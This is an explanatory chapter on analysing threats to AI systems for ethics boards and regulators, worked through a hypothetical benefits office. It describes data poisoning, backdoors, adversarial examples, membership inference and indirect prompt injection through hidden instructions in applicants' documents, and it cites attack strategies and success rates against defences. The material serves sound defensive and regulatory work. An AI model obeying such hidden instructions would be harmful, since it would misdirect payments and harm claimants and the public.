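# Threat and vulnerability analysis of AI systems for ethical assessment and regulation

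## What the analysis is and why ethics and regulation need it

A threat and vulnerability analysis of an AI system is a structured study of how people could manipulate or corrupt the system, how it could fail without an attack, how likely each event is, and what harm would follow. The method comes from computer security, where engineers have long applied it to networks and programs. It has to be adapted for AI systems because much of their behaviour comes from data rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote and a colleague can read. An ethics board, a regulator or the head of a public office may need the results to decide whether a use of AI is acceptable, since that depends in part on what the system does when someone tries to turn it to another purpose.

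A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 applications a month. An AI system sends each one either to fast-track payment or to a caseworker who checks it by hand. The system also contains a language model (a program trained to produce text), which summarises the applicant's attached documents for the caseworker. Applicants never use the system themselves, but it affects how soon they receive their money.

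### Training, deployment and updates

Systems of this kind use machine learning, which means they are trained on examples that developers collect, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer writes. A training algorithm compares the model's answers with the recorded right answers and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the total error, which is measured by a loss function. The developers then test the finished model on examples they kept out of training. The invented office trained its sorting model on 50,000 past applications, each with the route that a caseworker had chosen, and tested it on another 1,000. The model chose the caseworker's route in 970 of those, an accuracy of 97 per cent.

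Errors in the training examples pass into the model. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Marcus Comiter's Belfer Center report for policymakers, gives the toy case of a face-recognition lock that should admit Alice and refuse Bob. An attacker swaps some of the training pictures of Alice for pictures of Bob, and the finished lock lets Bob in. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that attackers may also alter the labels, the parameters or the program code. Training can also go wrong without an attacker. If the office's caseworkers were harsher on applicants from one district, the model will tend to repeat the pattern, and the test will count the result as correct because the same caseworkers supplied the test answers.

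A deployed model's parameters stay fixed, so an attacker works through the inputs. Comiter's main example is a stop sign. A model can learn the colours and shapes of stop signs from thousands of photographs taken in varied light, and still mistake one for a green light once someone has stuck a few pieces of tape on it. Comiter points out that a finite training set cannot cover the unlimited number of alterations an attacker can invent. At the benefits office, an applicant might word a form so that the model picks the fast track, or hide instructions to the language model in an attached letter. Someone else might query the model repeatedly to find out about the people in its training data. An honest input can also cause an error if it is unlike anything in the training set, such as a new type of work contract.

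Many organisations periodically retrain their models on recent data, which reopens the training stage while the system is in public use. *Adversarial Attacks Against AI* (Andrew Patel, 2019) describes how an attacker can exploit such retraining in systems that flag unusual records, for example to detect card fraud. By feeding in slightly odd records over a long period, the attacker slowly shifts what the system treats as normal. Manipulation can also work quickly. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations, and Twitter users got it to produce racist tweets, a case described in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023). The invented office retrains every three months on its own latest decisions. Nobody checks a fast-tracked application again, so a wrong fast-track decision enters the next training set labelled as correct.

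Retraining is also one of the few ways to repair a model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) warn that it may be expensive or infeasible, and may make the model worse at its ordinary tasks. They add that vulnerabilities may be short-lived where models change often. A defence that worked on one version may also fail on the next.

### Threat, vulnerability and risk

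Suppose a householder keeps a spare key under a flowerpot. The *threat* is someone or something that could cause harm, together with the way it would happen, such as a burglar who looks under the pot and walks in. A storm that bursts the door open is also a threat. The *vulnerability* is a property of the house that lets the threat succeed, in the burglar's case the key's hiding place. Moving the key removes the vulnerability but not the burglar. The *risk* combines how likely the burglary is with how bad it would be, so it is small if the key only opens a shed of garden tools.

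Vassilev and colleagues use risk in much the same sense for AI, as a measure of both the danger of an event and the severity of its outcome. Vulnerability is harder to define. Musser and colleagues adopt a definition from software security, under which vulnerabilities are conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. Applying this definition requires someone to have decided what the system is supposed to prevent. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person whose sunglasses make them harder for a facial recognition system to identify, which may or may not count as an attack. The benefits office has the same difficulty with an applicant who asks a charity how best to phrase a claim. Inspecting the model cannot settle whether that is manipulation or good advice, so part of the ethical judgement comes before the first test.

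### Average performance and the worst case

The office's 97 per cent is an average over ordinary use. Let p(x) be the probability that an input x turns up in ordinary use, and e(x) be 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The expected error rate is the sum of p(x) × e(x) over all inputs. An input that almost never turns up adds almost nothing to this sum, even if the model gets it wrong. But attackers search the inputs they can produce for one where e(x) is 1, then send it as often as they like.

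With 10,000 applications a month, the invented office should expect about 300 chance errors, spread across the ordinary mix of applications. Suppose a fraudster finds a phrase that puts any application on the fast track, and uses it to get 200 false claims through. None of the 1,000 test applications contains the phrase, so the office would have measured the same 97 per cent whether or not the system had this vulnerability.

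A highly capable AI system can still be vulnerable to attack, even in the board game Go, where every game is a contest and the best programs play far better than people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. They won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting but lost to amateurs, because they had learned to provoke mistakes in one opponent rather than to play Go well. According to the follow-up study *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), people can understand and copy the attack, and can easily teach a novice to defend against it. The study examined three defences for Go programs and still described good worst-case performance in AI as an unsolved problem.

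The Go attackers had an advantage that a benefits fraudster lacks, since anyone can obtain KataGo and practise against it. The worst case depends on what an attacker can see and do, which accuracy figures don't measure. Attack tests give a better indication of the worst case, but no guarantee. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work. Testers can therefore prove that a vulnerability exists by exploiting it, but they learn much less from a run of failed attacks.

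### Do ethical safeguards depend on security?

SHERPA, an EU-funded project that began in 2018, studied the effects of AI and big data on ethics and human rights. Its eleven partners, listed in the European Commission's CORDIS database, came from six countries and included universities, companies and standards bodies. The project's recommendation on security, *Security*, argues that most safeguards for ethics and human rights in AI rely on the technical system working as it should, and that attackers can interfere with that system. It therefore calls technical security a "necessary condition" for the system's reliability and an "enabler" of the safeguards. SHERPA recommended that everyone who designs, builds or operates such a system analyse the threats to it before designing its protection, because different systems and attacks often need different protection. Where an attack could do substantial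 harm, the project also wanted operators to monitor inputs while the system runs.

*D4.3 SHERPA final recommendations* (Santiago and Stahl, 2021) bases the project's advice on ten case studies, five scenarios, a survey of more than 300 people, 45 interviews and a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds. Such evidence shows what informed people consider important, but determining whether safeguards depend on security requires examining the safeguards themselves.

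Two cases at the invented office support SHERPA. In both, a safeguard can fail while formally remaining in place. The office promises that a human being checks doubtful cases, but the caseworker reads a summary written by the language model. If a hidden instruction in a letter has shaped the summary, the caseworker relies on false information. The office also tests whether the model treats groups of applicants equally. A model with a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, can pass that test because the test data do not contain the trigger.

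Other safeguards do not depend on the AI system. For example, an applicant can still appeal to a tribunal that reads the original papers, even if the model is corrupted. SHERPA's phrase "most safeguards" allows for such cases. The word "necessary" is easier to defend if it means that people who rely on a safeguard need to know which attacks it withstands and how much effort it would take to defeat it. If it meant that a safeguard required perfect security, hardly any AI system could have one, because Vassilev and colleagues describe theoretical results which imply that some systems can never be fully robust.

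However, security does not make a use acceptable. Suppose the invented office had its model steer expensive but lawful claims into a queue that nobody works on. Good security would then only keep outsiders from disturbing the arrangement. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) used the case of facial recognition to argue that defences against attack can help suppress dissent and keep investigators away from a system. They based this prediction on examples and did not measure how often it happens, but it is enough to refute any general rule that more security is better for the people concerned. Comiter, who wrote chiefly about national security, similarly conceded that fooling an AI system may protect people under an autocratic government, as tools for hiding internet traffic do.

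Protecting a system can also harm honest people. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a system optimised to resist attack may be less accurate and less fair. An office that hardens its sorting model might stop some fraud but send more honest applicants to the slow queue, and somebody has to decide whether that trade-off is right. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately give no advice in their taxonomy on how much risk is acceptable because, they say, this depends on the application.

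SHERPA's order of work therefore applies to designing protection, but the question of whether to use the system at all still comes first. Musser and colleagues ask organisations with high-risk systems to consider whether using AI itself harms underrepresented groups. SHERPA also treated security as only one part of ethics. Its *AI ethics and human rights* lists security as one of nine recommendations, alongside impact assessment and a regulatory framework.

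### How security research reached policy

Attacks on machine learning systems predate the policy debate about them. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated computer worm signatures, and 2008, against spam filters. Lawyers began to address these attacks about a decade later. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) asked researchers to rank attacks and defences so that policymakers could work out what standard of care to expect. It also asked researchers to consider civil liberties.

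Comiter's 2019 report told policymakers that these weaknesses were not bugs that a programmer could fix and that existing security policy could not deal with them. It proposed "AI Security Compliance" programmes, modelled on the rules for payment cards and mandatory for government and high-risk private uses. The threat still lay largely in the future. In July 2019 Patel, who worked on SHERPA's security study at the company F-Secure, wrote that attacks with specially crafted inputs had so far been purely academic, although people had been gaming search engines and spam filters for years. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took up the subject in December 2021 with *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*.

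Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford programme held a workshop for security specialists, lawyers and officials in July 2022, and Musser and colleagues published its conclusions in April 2023. The participants were more cautious than Comiter. They thought the existing procedures for tracking and disclosing software flaws were probably broad enough to cover many AI vulnerabilities, and they did not call for comprehensive legislation on liability. Most known attacks had so far taken place in research settings, but the participants expected the danger to grow. Both reports are now dated. In March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues wrote that such attacks had occurred under real-world conditions and were becoming more sophisticated, and the European Union now has binding rules on AI.

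Musser and colleagues reasoned that if nobody can fully repair a vulnerability, organisations will more often leave systems with known vulnerabilities running. This observation from the workshop has held up better than the legal advice. Someone then decides that other people must live with the residual risk, which is what remains after protective measures. Those who make or review that decision need to know what the risk is and who bears it.

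The analyst first defines what belongs to the system, which attackers to assume and whom the consequences reach. The next step is to test how the running system responds to hostile inputs, and then to test its training data and bought-in components. Failures that involve no attacker need to be examined separately, because attack tests are not designed to find them. The analyst rates each finding by likelihood and severity, and passes the ratings to the people who judge whether the hypothetical office may impose the risk and to those who choose or write the rules. It must also be settled who should do the testing and who must be told the results. The tests need to be repeated when the system changes, which at this office means every three months.

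## Deciding what to examine: system, attackers and affected people

Before testing a system, the analyst writes a threat model that states what needs protection and from whom, and what the analyst assumes an attacker knows and can do. In *ADMIn*, Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss divide the work into modelling, which produces an abstract picture of the system, and enumeration, which uses that picture to find threats. They found few systematic methods for organisations to identify threats to the AI they use, and say that such organisations rely instead on vendor information or haphazard lists. The order of steps varies, and the draft European standard prEN 18282 has its own, but analysts commonly draw the system, identify what needs protection, work out who might attack and how, and then choose tests.

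From here on, the invented benefits office is simpler, and new numbers replace the earlier ones. It receives 100,000 applications a year, with attached documents such as payslips, rent confirmations and doctors' letters. A single language model, licensed from a provider, reads each application and sorts it into "pay" or "check by hand". "Pay" releases the money without further review, while "check by hand" puts the application in a queue for a caseworker. Once a year the office retrains the model on 20,000 cases that staff have corrected.

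### Drawing the system and its boundaries

The drawing shows the system's components and the data that flow between them. At the invented office, the applicant's browser sends the form and documents to a web server. A program extracts the text and joins it to the office's standing instructions, and the combined text goes to the model. The model's answer goes to the payment system or to the caseworkers' queue. The caseworkers' corrections go to a store of training cases, and from there back into the model.

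The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, where data from sources the office does not control reach parts of the system it relies on. In No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter with a worked threat model, the user's browser has low trust, the interface that receives requests has medium trust, and the databases and model behind it have high trust. That layout suits a system that only answers requests. At the benefits office it would hide a problem, because the 20,000 training cases sit on the office's own server but applicants and their landlords, doctors and employers wrote much of the text in them. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) told Microsoft's engineers to assume that someone has already compromised both the training data and their supplier. The analyst should therefore judge trust by who wrote the data, regardless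 of where the office stores them.

Another boundary belongs between the office's instructions and the letter, which comes from a stranger. It is easy to draw but hard to enforce, because the model receives both as one text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many vulnerabilities of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and compare it to the flaw that has let attackers insert commands into databases for decades. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this lack of separation by hiding instructions in a document or web page that the model reads.

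The drawing also has to match the system the office runs, which may differ from the one in the design documents. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends finding out how the model's input text is put together, which outside sources it draws on, where a person has to approve something, and how the system enforces that. According to the same guidance, many teams find that AI systems fail more often in the gaps between components than at their obvious boundaries. Suppose the invented office's model answers "probably pay", which is neither of the two permitted answers. If a programmer made payment the default for such answers, anyone who can confuse the model can get money out of the office. A drawing with only two arrows leaving the model would not show this.

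An inventory of components, which the industry calls an AI bill of materials, helps complete the drawing. The office can list its own programs and data but probably cannot see what the provider trained the model on. The analyst should mark this part of the drawing as unknown.

### What needs protection, and for whom

A list of the office's own assets would contain the benefits budget, the model, staff time, confidential records and the office's reputation. Suppose that a landlord who wants a tenant to leave has to write the rent confirmation for the tenant's application, and hides in it an instruction for the model to answer "check by hand". If this happened to 100 of the 100,000 applications, the office might not notice the time lost to 100 hand checks. But 100 households would wait for money they are entitled to, and some would fall behind with the rent, as the landlord intended.

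The analyst's choice of which assets to list can decide the ethical result before any test takes place, even though a tester would measure the same attack success rate with either list. If the list covers only the office's assets, an ethics board would read about a small staffing cost and might reasonably accept it. If it also includes the households' income, the board would have to ask whether the office may let strangers delay people's rent money.

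Published guidance steers analysts toward the narrow list. *AI Threats* defines an asset as anything of value within a system or organisation. Marshall and colleagues framed most of their review questions around harm to the company, its customers and its users, although one, about what it would take to trick the service into denying access to legitimate users, does cover the landlord's attack. Microsoft's newer guidance criticises older threat models for overlooking harms such as bias and misplaced reliance on wrong answers, and warns that teams tend to under-protect abstract assets such as correctness. Yet its list of common assets still begins with the safety and trust of users, which at the benefits office would cover the staff but not the applicants or their children.

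The analyst can find the missing people by following the drawing outwards from each answer the model can give to those who would live with the consequences if it were wrong. A wrong "check by hand" affects the applicant and the household. A wrong "pay" costs public money, and may later hurt an honest applicant who must repay money already spent. The documents also describe people who never applied. An application might contain the new address of someone who has fled a violent partner. A list of office assets would include this address as one confidential record among many. Protective measures affect people too. If the office rejected every handwritten document because its text is harder to screen, applicants whose doctors or landlords write by hand would bear the burden.

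The analyst then adds each of these interests to the list with its owner, for example "rent money on time (applicant)" or "address stays secret (former partner)". The analyst will need to know the owner when rating the severity of a harm later, because the same event can be trivial for the office and disastrous for a household.

A list of affected people needs a cut-off, since a delayed payment also affects the applicant's grocer. The analyst could include anyone who might lose income, housing, safety or legal rights because of a wrong answer or a leaked document, and should write the cut-off down so that others can dispute it. Engineers on the security team may object that they have no special competence to judge family hardship, which is a good reason to consult people outside the team.

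Microsoft describes threat modelling as a shared responsibility of engineering, product and design staff, who all work for the organisation that builds the system. The benefits office would also need its caseworkers, who know how they handle the queue in practice, and its data protection officer. Outside the office, it should ask applicants whose claims it has wrongly delayed, charities that advise claimants, and interpreters or disability groups whose clients submit unusual documents. These people can say how long a household can manage without the money and which documents an applicant cannot obtain in any other form. Their answers are most useful before the analyst chooses the tests.

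Some applicants may fear that criticising the office will hurt their claims, so a charity may be better placed to ask them, though it mostly knows the people who seek its help. Consultation can also conflict with secrecy, because a detailed list of promising attacks would help attackers. The office can ask people about consequences, such as what a six-week delay would do to them, without explaining how an attacker might cause one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation similarly requires organisations assessing the impact of risky data processing to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives where appropriate, but without endangering the security of the processing. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between those who bear a risk, those who gain from it and those who decide on it is useful once the analyst knows who these people are.

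### Describing the attackers

Some applicants will also appear in the threat model as attackers. The analyst should describe them by what they do, for instance "an applicant who hides instructions in a document", because listing "applicants" as attackers would cast suspicion on everyone who applies. The analyst can make these descriptions precise by using the five characteristics by which Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

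The two types of system are predictive AI, which assigns a category or estimates a number, and generative AI, which produces content such as text. The office's model is generative but does a predictive job, a combination that Vassilev and colleagues mention in passing, so both halves of their taxonomy apply. Indirect prompt injection appears only in the half on generative AI, while the half on predictive AI is the only one to cover evasion, which means altering an input so that the model puts it in the wrong category. An applicant could try either attack at this office, so an analyst who read just one half would miss one of them.

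An attack can happen during training or deployment. Generative models usually go through two rounds of training, often in different organisations. In the example, the provider trained the model on a very large collection of text, and the office retrains it on its own cases but can inspect only this second round.

The attacker's goal may be to violate the system's integrity, availability or privacy. At the office, getting a false claim paid violates integrity, as does the landlord's trick. An attacker violates availability by sending in thousands of very long documents so that nobody's application gets through. An attacker violates privacy by using the model's answers to find out whether a particular person is among the 20,000 training cases, since this reveals that the person has claimed benefits. Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions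 on the model's output. Misuse hardly matters here because applicants never see what the model writes.

Capabilities describe what the attacker controls. For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues consider whether the attacker can control the training data, model, inputs or source code, send queries, or set the labels, which are the right answers recorded for the training examples. At the office, an applicant can plant a strange phrase in a document that ends up among the 20,000 training cases, but a caseworker decides whether that case is labelled "pay". A corrupt caseworker can also set the label and so has a much easier task. A backdoor attack requires control over some of the training data and over a later input that contains the trigger, and a gang that files claims every year would have both.

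The last characteristic, knowledge, ranges from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, through grey-box attacks to black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send inputs and observe the answers. An ordinary applicant is close to the black-box end and learns only whether the money came quickly. Testers often assume a white-box attacker to measure the worst case, so the success rates they find probably overstate what an applicant could achieve. Black-box tests, however, give little indication of what a dishonest employee of the provider could do. With enough queries, an attacker who starts with little knowledge may also be able to build a working imitation of a model and then prepare stronger attacks on the copy.

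Analysts also have to judge how much effort an attacker would make. *AI Threats* describes criminals who set up a fake hotel, with a lobby and housekeeping, to get into the computer of a mining company's chief executive. Almost a year later, they used the executive's email account to instruct the finance chief to wire them millions. Nobody would make that much effort for one rent allowance, but a gang might do so to find a phrase that gets any application paid, especially since it could sell the phrase to others.

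Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an attacker from their taxonomy, and they leave conventional cyberattacks, such as the theft of a caseworker's password, to existing computer security classifications.

### Three aids for listing threats

The oldest of the aids in common use is STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers developed for ordinary software. The analyst goes through the drawing and asks at each component and each flow of data whether any of six types of threat could occur. The initials of the six types form the name:

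- Spoofing is pretending to be someone else, such as filing a claim in a neighbour's name.
- Tampering is changing data or programs, such as editing the stored training cases.
- Repudiation is denying an action that nobody can prove. A caseworker might change the outcome of a case and leave no trace.
- Information disclosure is letting data reach people who should not have them.
- Denial of service is making the system unavailable, for example by flooding the application form.
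- Elevation of privilege is gaining powers that one should not have, as when an applicant gets into a caseworker's account.

STRIDE is thorough because it applies the same six questions to every arrow in the drawing, and it covers the ordinary cyberattacks that the NIST taxonomy omits. It fits attacks on the model's judgement less well. For example, a letter with hidden instructions can arrive under the applicant's true name and through the proper form, without any break-in. Marshall and colleagues stretched the traditional categories to cover such cases. They matched targeted misclassification with elevation of privilege, reasoning that the attacker now controls the model, and random misclassification with a temporary denial of service. They considered discovering who is in the training data a privacy issue for staff outside security to handle. That division is risky for a benefits office,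 because each team may assume that the other is dealing with the problem. None of the six types covers an honest application that the model gets wrong.

MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI. It groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's successive aims, from gathering information to causing damage. MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques in the version of May 2026, up from 15 and 66 in September 2025. The training company EC-Council counts 57 case studies in ATLAS. An analyst can use ATLAS to turn a vague worry into a sequence of steps. At the benefits office, a gang might search the office's website for a description of the system, build a substitute model to practise on, and then submit a document that evades the real one. ATLAS has an entry for each of these steps. It also grades techniques by the evidence for their use, according to MITRE's *Updates*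 (2025). The grade "feasible", for example, means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

A record of attacks depends on who contributes to it. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank sixteen contributors to the latest phase of work, all of them companies, including banks, security firms and a hospital operator. Such companies might never hear of an attack on benefit claimants, so its absence from ATLAS would be weak evidence that it doesn't happen. ATLAS is also not meant to cover accidents. Analysts without a security background may struggle to connect its tactics to a drawing of the system. *AI Threats* regroups the tactics by the part of the system under attack, such as the data, the model or the bought-in components. MITRE now publishes a new version of ATLAS every month, so analysts should record in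 the threat model which version they used.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes short ranked lists of security risks. Its current *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (OWASP, 2026), issued in August 2026, covers software that contains a large language model. Prompt injection comes first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, meaning that a model can do more, or act more independently, than its task requires. For the first time, OWASP checked its members' votes against a collection of incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the collection held 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

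The two sources differed most on misinformation, OWASP's term for wrong but credible output. Voters put it near the bottom, but it came near the top by number of incidents, and it ended up seventh. Prompt injection showed the opposite pattern. It would have missed the top ten on incident numbers alone, according to Coker (2026) in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low number to developers working hard to prevent these attacks, so that fewer successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible, but the number would also be low if victims seldom noticed the attacks.

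The analyst for the benefits office can use the list to check quickly for common problems they may have forgotten. The third item is one such problem, because the office lets the word "pay" trigger a payment without a human decision. The ranks are less useful because they describe language-model applications in general, and the harm to a family whose rent money arrives late is unlikely to be recorded in a vulnerability database. A separate list from OWASP (2025) covers agents, which are systems that choose and carry out actions themselves. The office would need that list if it later allowed the model to write to applicants or look up their bank records.

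The three aids work best together. STRIDE covers the whole drawing, ATLAS adds ways of attacking the model, and the OWASP list includes misinformation, which can occur without an attacker. An appendix to the 2026 list links its entries to ATLAS and eight other frameworks, which makes duplicates easier to spot. The analyst still has to write down whom each threat would harm, because these aids sort threats by what happens to the system.

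### Choosing what to test

Few organisations can test everything on the resulting list. Microsoft advises teams to set priorities by how bad the outcome would be and to use likelihood to decide how to respond. This makes particular sense before testing, when nobody has good figures for likelihood. Priorities should also depend on whether the result could change a decision. If the office would keep the hand checks whatever a test showed, the time is better spent on another threat.

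Some threats require a change to the system before any testing. Microsoft suggests asking early what a system should never do, and rethinking any feature that nobody can secure without unacceptable harm to the people concerned. The invented office might decide that the model must never refuse a claim or demand repayment by itself. It could also have the software send every unrecognised answer, such as "probably pay", to a caseworker, which would take less work than a series of attack tests.

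The table gives the threat model that the invented office might end up with.

| Threat | Attacker and access | Stage and goal | Who bears the harm | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions produce "pay" | Dishonest applicant or gang; controls the documents, sees only the outcome | Deployment, integrity | Taxpayers; honest applicants if the office tightens its checks | Test for manipulation |
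| Hidden instructions produce "check by hand" | Landlord or other third party; controls one document | Deployment, integrity | Applicant and household | Test for manipulation |
| A planted phrase enters the 20,000 training cases | Gang that files every year; controls text but not labels | Training, integrity | Taxpayers | Test for poisoned data |
| False corrections enter the training cases | Corrupt caseworker; controls labels | Training, integrity | Applicants whom the caseworker disfavours; taxpayers | Test for poisoned data |
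| The provider's model contains a backdoor | Someone at the provider or its suppliers; controls the model | Training, integrity | Applicants and taxpayers | Test the bought-in component |
| Answers reveal who is in the training cases | Person with a stolen staff login; can send many queries | Deployment, privacy | Past applicants | Test for data extraction |
| A flood of long documents blocks the system | Anyone who can open the form | Deployment, availability | Everyone waiting for money | Ordinary load test |
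| The model misreads an unusual but honest document | None | Deployment | Applicant and household | Failure analysis |

The first two rows involve the same technique and nearly the same test. An office that considered only its own assets would probably have listed only the first row, and its testers would have tried only to get the model to pay claims. The assumptions in the access column can become false. For example, if the provider published the model's parameters, a gang could practise on its own copy before filing a claim, and black-box tests would no longer be enough for the first row.

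## Testing whether inputs can manipulate a system or extract its data

For three threats in the invented office's table, an attacker only needs to be able to send the running system an input or read its answers. A dishonest applicant or a landlord could hide instructions in a document, and a person with a stolen staff login could question the model about its training cases. Testers carry out these attacks themselves, usually on a copy of the system, and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that achieve a stated goal under a stated threat model.

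### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. If x is the original input and y its right answer, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, L is its loss function, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the size limit. The attacker changes the input to raise the loss, which training had lowered by adjusting the parameters. The limit keeps the correct answer the same, since a stop sign with a few faint specks is still a stop sign. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker instead looks for the change that brings the model's output closest to that answer.

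A toy model shows why a small change to an input can be enough to change the output. Suppose the model takes 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and outputs "stop sign" if the total is above zero. An attacker takes a picture that scores 1.5, darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02, and brightens all the others by the same amount. Each pixel lowers the total by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2, to −0.5, so the model no longer outputs "stop sign". A person would probably see no difference between the two pictures.

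The same approach works on real networks, though they are more complicated than a sum. The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the error. Vassilev and colleagues describe the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by one small step in the direction that raises the error, and projected gradient descent, which takes many steps and brings the total change back within the size limit after each one. Both methods need the model's parameters. An attacker without them can estimate the gradient from the confidence scores that some systems return. If the system returns only its answer, the attacker can search along the border where one answer switches to another, or prepare the input on a different model and hope that it also works on the target.

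Text is harder to attack in this way because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, as the brightness of a pixel can, and the altered text still has to make sense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and recommends methods that work on the wording itself. At the invented office, the limit on how much an input could change would be practical. An applicant could reword a rent confirmation repeatedly, but it would still have to look like a rent confirmation to any caseworker who opened it.

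### Why a language model follows a stranger's instructions

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the model's input, often to get around its owner's restrictions (commonly called a jailbreak). Nobody outside the office types into its model, so applicants and landlords can only use indirect prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a document.

Ordinary software can be built to keep commands separate from data. A banking program prints the text in a payment reference field even if that text is an order to transfer money. A language model receives one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses the whole sequence to calculate which token is likely to come next. When an office uses a model to process a landlord's letter, the office's instructions and the letter are both in that sequence, so both affect the answer. Developers put markers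 around the instructions and train the model to obey text in one position and only process text in another. But the model learns this distinction from examples, and unusual text can cause it to obey what it should only process.

The wording of a sentence doesn't determine whether a model should consider it or ignore it. A doctor may ask in a letter that the reader disregard an earlier certificate, and a model that sorts benefit claims should take that request into account, but it should ignore any instruction in the same letter about how to sort the claim.

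Nasr and colleagues tested a defence called Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. One successful attack presented the harmful task as a step that the user's request required, so repeating the request did not stop it. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted the attacks from a public competition into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy was to insert text that looked like the model's own reasoning.

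The security specialist Bruce Schneier says in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected that the result behind this claim concerned jailbreaks, and that a different type of model might keep instructions separate from untrusted text. The reader has a point, since reading both as a single sequence is a feature of current designs. But an office that buys a model today gets one of those designs. Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what a model can do and keeping untrusted text away from the steps that decide its actions.

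### Getting training data out of a model

A membership inference attack tries to find out whether a particular person, such as a neighbour, is among the training cases. Models tend to fit their training examples more closely than other examples, so if the model is unusually confident about the neighbour's details, the neighbour was probably among the 20,000 training cases. Testers can run the attack on equal numbers of training cases and similar unused cases and measure how often it tells them apart. Guessing would be right half the time. Even if the attack's average accuracy is close to that, it may still reliably identify a few people because their cases are unusual, so testers should look at those cases separately.

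Model inversion infers the probable content of a model's training data from its answers. For example, an attacker who knows most of a person's record might try different values for a missing entry, such as an illness, and keep the one that produces the highest confidence score. Generative models may also reproduce passages of their training text. Each answer from the office's model reveals little because it can only be "pay" or "check by hand". It would reveal more if the staff screen also showed a confidence score, which caseworkers may not need.

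### Designing an attack test

The tester first writes down what counts as success. At the invented office, one test succeeds if hidden instructions get "pay" for an application that should have a hand check, and another succeeds if they get "check by hand" for an application that the office should pay at once. Each attempt needs a control, the same document without the hidden text. Without it, the tester might count one of the model's ordinary errors as a successful attack.

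Small differences in how a tester defines a successful attack can greatly change the measured success rate. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, attacked agents that operate websites for a user. They displayed pop-ups with harmless wording, such as a request to sign in again, but the buttons led to a page under the attacker's control or started a download. They recorded separately whether the agent reached the attacker's page, whether it did anything there, and whether it completed the harmful action. In one setting with a defence called SnapGuard, the agent reached the page in 76.7 per cent of the runs that included such a page but never interacted with it, so a tester could have reported a success rate of either 76.7 per cent or zero.

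The tester also has to decide how much the attacker knows about the defences. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues studied, runs the model a second time on a harmless task and compares the two runs. Their automated attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without information about MELON and 95 per cent with full knowledge of how it works. A dishonest applicant is unlikely to know the office's defences in detail, but a former employee might. Security engineers also generally don't want a defence to depend on secrecy.

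Test results should also state the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic, an AI developer, published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. In a restricted programming task, none of 200 attempts succeeded. At the benefits office, a landlord usually submits only one letter and never sees the model's answer, whereas a gang can file many claims and learn from each.

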